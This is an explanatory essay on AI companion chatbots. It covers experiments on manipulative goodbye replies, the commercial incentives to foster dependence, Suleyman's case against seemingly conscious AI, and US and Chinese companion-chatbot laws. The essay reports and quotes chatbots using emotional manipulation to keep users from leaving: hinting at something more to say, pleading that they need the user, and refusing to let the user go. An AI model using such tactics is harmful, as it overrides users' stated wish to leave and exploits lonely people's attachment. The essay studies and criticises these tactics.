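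The team then tested five of the six tactics on 1,161 American adults. After 15 minutes with a chatbot, each participant said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or a manipulative one taken from the audit. They could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the same manipulative replies, or a plainer neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent such messages.

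| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time before leaving | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hinting at something still to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Refusing to let the user go | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Saying it is too soon to leave | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
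| Pleading that it needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply. De Freitas and colleagues report that engagement rose by up to 14 times, but from a low base. People sent an average of 0.23 messages after a neutral goodbye and 3.6 after the hint. Even the hint kept them less than 90 seconds longer.

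People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The hint made them curious, and most of the other tactics made them angry enough to answer back. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message, and three-quarters of those people had repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite. When the chatbot told one person that it feared being alone again, the person reassured it that it had been "more than enough".

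The hint "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" kept people chatting longest, yet it made them no more likely to say they would quit the app, criticise it to others or want its maker sued. When the chatbot refused to let the user go, agreement that the company deserved to be sued rose from 17 to 37 out of 100. A company that watched only for complaints would therefore stop its chatbot from pleading with users to stay, but keep the hint. The hint might work less well with repeated use, which these experiments couldn't show because they tested each person only once.

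The hint also worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, so it doesn't depend on an established bond. Pleading might depend on one, though. Guilt did not explain why anyone stayed in the experiment, but the participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and someone who has looked after a companion for a year could feel much guiltier.

The heaviest users probably get such replies most often. In data from Cleverbot, Flourish and the chatbot in the week-long loneliness experiment, users said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of conversations, but the rate rose with the number of messages and passed 50% in some of the longest conversations.

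### Reasons to hold back

Relationships and personal reflection account for about 2% of ChatGPT messages, so a company like OpenAI has much more to lose from an assistant that irritates people at work than to gain from one that flirts. Participants in the British trial found warm versions no more helpful than cold ones. Users who are attached to a model also make it harder to replace. When ChatGPT users protested the loss of GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, then faced the same protest again when it retired the model.

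Chatbot companies face growing legal risk. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits over harm to minors, according to AlgeriaTech. In October, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reported that eight states had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults. A large verdict could cost the maker of a small companion app more than it earns in several years.

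Some laboratories also discourage reliance in the rules they publish for their models. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, it should provide that support and help the person find other sources. OpenAI's rules similarly oppose unhealthy emotional dependence. Outsiders can test a model against published rules, but a company can follow them most easily while companionship is a small part of its income.

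### Suleyman's argument against seemingly conscious AI

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, objects to making AI seem conscious. In an August 2025 essay, he argued that developers could soon build "seemingly conscious AI" by combining abilities that mostly exist already, such as fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory, goals of its own and claims to have experiences. Such a system would not need to be conscious to convince people that it was.

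Suleyman expects many people to be convinced that human-like AI is conscious. Some would become detached from reality or from other people, and others would campaign for AI rights, which he thinks would distract from the needs of humans and animals. He argues that companies should choose not to build such a system, since nobody would build one by accident. He says their AI should present itself only as AI and never claim to suffer or feel jealousy. Microsoft can follow this advice and still sell a friendly product, since it markets its assistant, Copilot, as an AI companion.

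The British trial supports part of Suleyman's prediction. After a month, people who had talked to warm chatbots rated how conscious AI assistants seem 11 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who had talked to cold ones. But the warm chatbots differed in several ways, including kindness, humour and claims to have feelings. If the claims caused the higher ratings, companies can drop them and keep the kindness. If kindness alone is enough, following Suleyman's advice would mean giving up much of what makes a chatbot comforting. ELIZA claimed very little, and some users still felt that it understood them.

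Other critics reply that nobody knows whether a future AI could be conscious. If a company trained its models never to mention feelings, people would be less likely to mistake them for conscious beings, but they would also be less likely to notice if a model really was conscious. This matters less for existing chatbots, because they learned to talk about feelings from human writing, so what they say about themselves is poor evidence either way. The risk of missing a conscious AI is a better reason to study AI consciousness by other means than to let companion apps claim to be in pain.

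### What the law requires

Two American states have led in regulating AI companions. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has applied since January 2026. New York's first companion law, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The state's second, *S. 9051--B* (2026), protects minors and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

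| | California SB 243 | New York, 2025 law | New York, law for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users it is AI | If a reasonable person could be misled, and always for known minors | Everyone, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours | No suggestion that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions |
| Breaks | Reminder every three hours for known minors | None | None |
| Crises | Must have a protocol and refer users at risk to crisis services | Must detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services | No encouragement of suicide or self-harm |
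| Age | Measures against sexual content for known minors | No special rule | Twelve banned features, with age checks |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Up to $15,000 a day | Up to $25,000 per violation |

From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Another California law, signed in September 2026, requires developers to publish yearly assessments of the risks to children and undergo independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026).

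The definitions in these laws determine whether they cover the assistants that most people use for company. New York's 2025 law covers only systems that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters, so a chatbot that never asks such questions is exempt. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, California's definition is slightly broader because it is based on whether a system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products.

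New York's law for minors covers almost any chatbot that holds open-ended conversations. It forbids flattery, emotional appeals, claims to have a relationship with the child and encouragement to keep secrets. A company may offer these features only to users it has found to be adults, and it can't just take a user's word that they are over 18. It must offer more than one way to prove age, including one that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous. A company that finds these checks too troublesome could remove the features for everybody.

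The same law would rule out some behaviour that might help children. A chatbot could not use what a child had told it about health or personal matters in an earlier session, so if a girl said on Monday that classmates were bullying her, it could not ask about the bullying on Wednesday. It also could not ask about her feelings unless she raised them. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several categories are so broad that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

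China has national rules for services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer continuing emotional interaction. Five agencies issued them as interim measures on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15, according to Latham & Watkins. Han Kun (2026), a Chinese law firm, describes them as the first rules to treat "anthropomorphic inducement" as the main risk. Article 12 requires users to be identified, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services*.

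The draft of these measures was stricter than the American state laws in some respects. According to Mayer Brown (2026), it required providers to tell users they were talking to AI, prompt them to take a break after two hours and let them leave without obstruction. It also barred providers from imitating an elderly user's relatives. The final version may differ on these details.

American federal law lags behind. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they measure and limit harm to children. The order sets no rules for chatbots.

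Proposals in Congress focus on minors. The GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, would bar companies from offering them AI companions. The SAFE KIDS Act responds to concern about children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A bill from Senators Kim and Husted would require safeguards for parents and forbid romantic interactions with children, as News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports. A Senate committee has advanced four bills on addictive design and chatbots, but they conflict with a package the House has passed, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

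In December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Nelson Mullins notes that a presidential order cannot override state law as an act of Congress can, so the state rules stand unless a court strikes them down.

### Whether disclosure reduces dependence

A notice that a companion is AI protects people who would otherwise be deceived, like the bereaved woman who wrote to Anna for a year. It probably does little to reduce dependence, because most dependent users already know they are talking to an AI. Replika users grieved for companions they knew were software, and participants in the British trial grew sadder at parting from a companion they knew was AI.

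Alex Bores, a New York legislator, gives a better argument for repeated notices. He told Gothamist, in *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, that users know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts the attachment as it forms. If he is right, a notice can help even when it tells users nothing new.

Three hours is a long time between notices, though. A woman who talks to her companion from 8:00 to 10:50 every evening spends nearly twenty hours a week with it and sees one notice a day, at the start. After a month she will probably dismiss it without reading it. A company could test whether notices help by showing them every 30 minutes to a random half of its adult users, then comparing the two groups' distress during an outage. It should also check whether the notices make lonely people feel worse.

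Rules about behaviour seem more promising than rules about labels, since they can remove a tactic known to keep people talking. But they may miss the most effective tactic, which is for the chatbot to hint that it has one more thing to say. Even New York's law for minors might not clearly forbid this, because the chatbot isn't claiming to have feelings or a relationship with the user. De Freitas suggests that regulators ask whether a feature supports the user or makes it harder to leave, and the hint would fail that test.

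### A customer who makes friends

Suppose a man moves to a new city, knows nobody and pays $10 a month for a companion app. The company spends $2 of that running the app and keeps $8. At first their interests mostly align, because he wants pleasant evenings and the company wants him to find them worth $10.

Suppose a man pays $8 a month for a companion app, and in the fifth month he joins a running club and makes two friends. He now has less use for the app, but the company still wants him to subscribe. It could congratulate him, or it could try to keep him by having the companion say that it has missed him and has something to tell him.

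Suppose a companion app charges $8 a month. If 10% of users cancel each month, the average user stays for ten months and brings in $80. If the company improves the app so that it helps more people find friends, and cancellations rise to 20% a month, the average user stays for five months and brings in $40.

Recommendations could make up the difference. If every two users brought in one new subscriber, and the new subscribers did the same, the better app would earn $80 for each original customer. Dating apps face a similar problem, and one of them, Hinge, advertises itself as "designed to be deleted". But people readily tell others how they met their partner, and may be less willing to admit that a chatbot helped them go out more.

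Charging the man a single $100 fee for a year's use would also help. The company would make $90 if he left after five months and $80 if he left after ten, so it would no longer earn less if he made friends and left early. But it would make even more if he found the app useless and left after one month. Buyers would therefore need a free trial or reliable reviews, and many would hesitate to pay $100 for an app they had not tried.

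A health service could pay the company for results instead. Suppose that after six months, 40 of every 100 users of the ordinary app have made a friend, compared with 60 of every 100 users of the better one. If the better app reduces the company's profit by $4,000 per 100 users, the company would gain from offering it only if the bonus for each user with a new friend exceeded $200. The service would then pay at least $12,000 for 20 extra people with friends, because it would also pay for the 40 who would have made a friend anyway. It could pay much less by comparing users with a randomly chosen group on the ordinary app and rewarding only the difference. Someone other than the company would have to count the new friends, and would have to ask about human friends, since users might otherwise include the companion.

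Rules can limit what the company does to keep him, even if it would still prefer that he stayed. A regulator could require cancelling to be as easy as signing up, and forbid the companion to plead, hint or bargain when a user says goodbye. It could also require the company to keep the character and its memories for a year after a user cancels, at no charge. The man could then leave without feeling that he was destroying something, and come back if the running club broke up.
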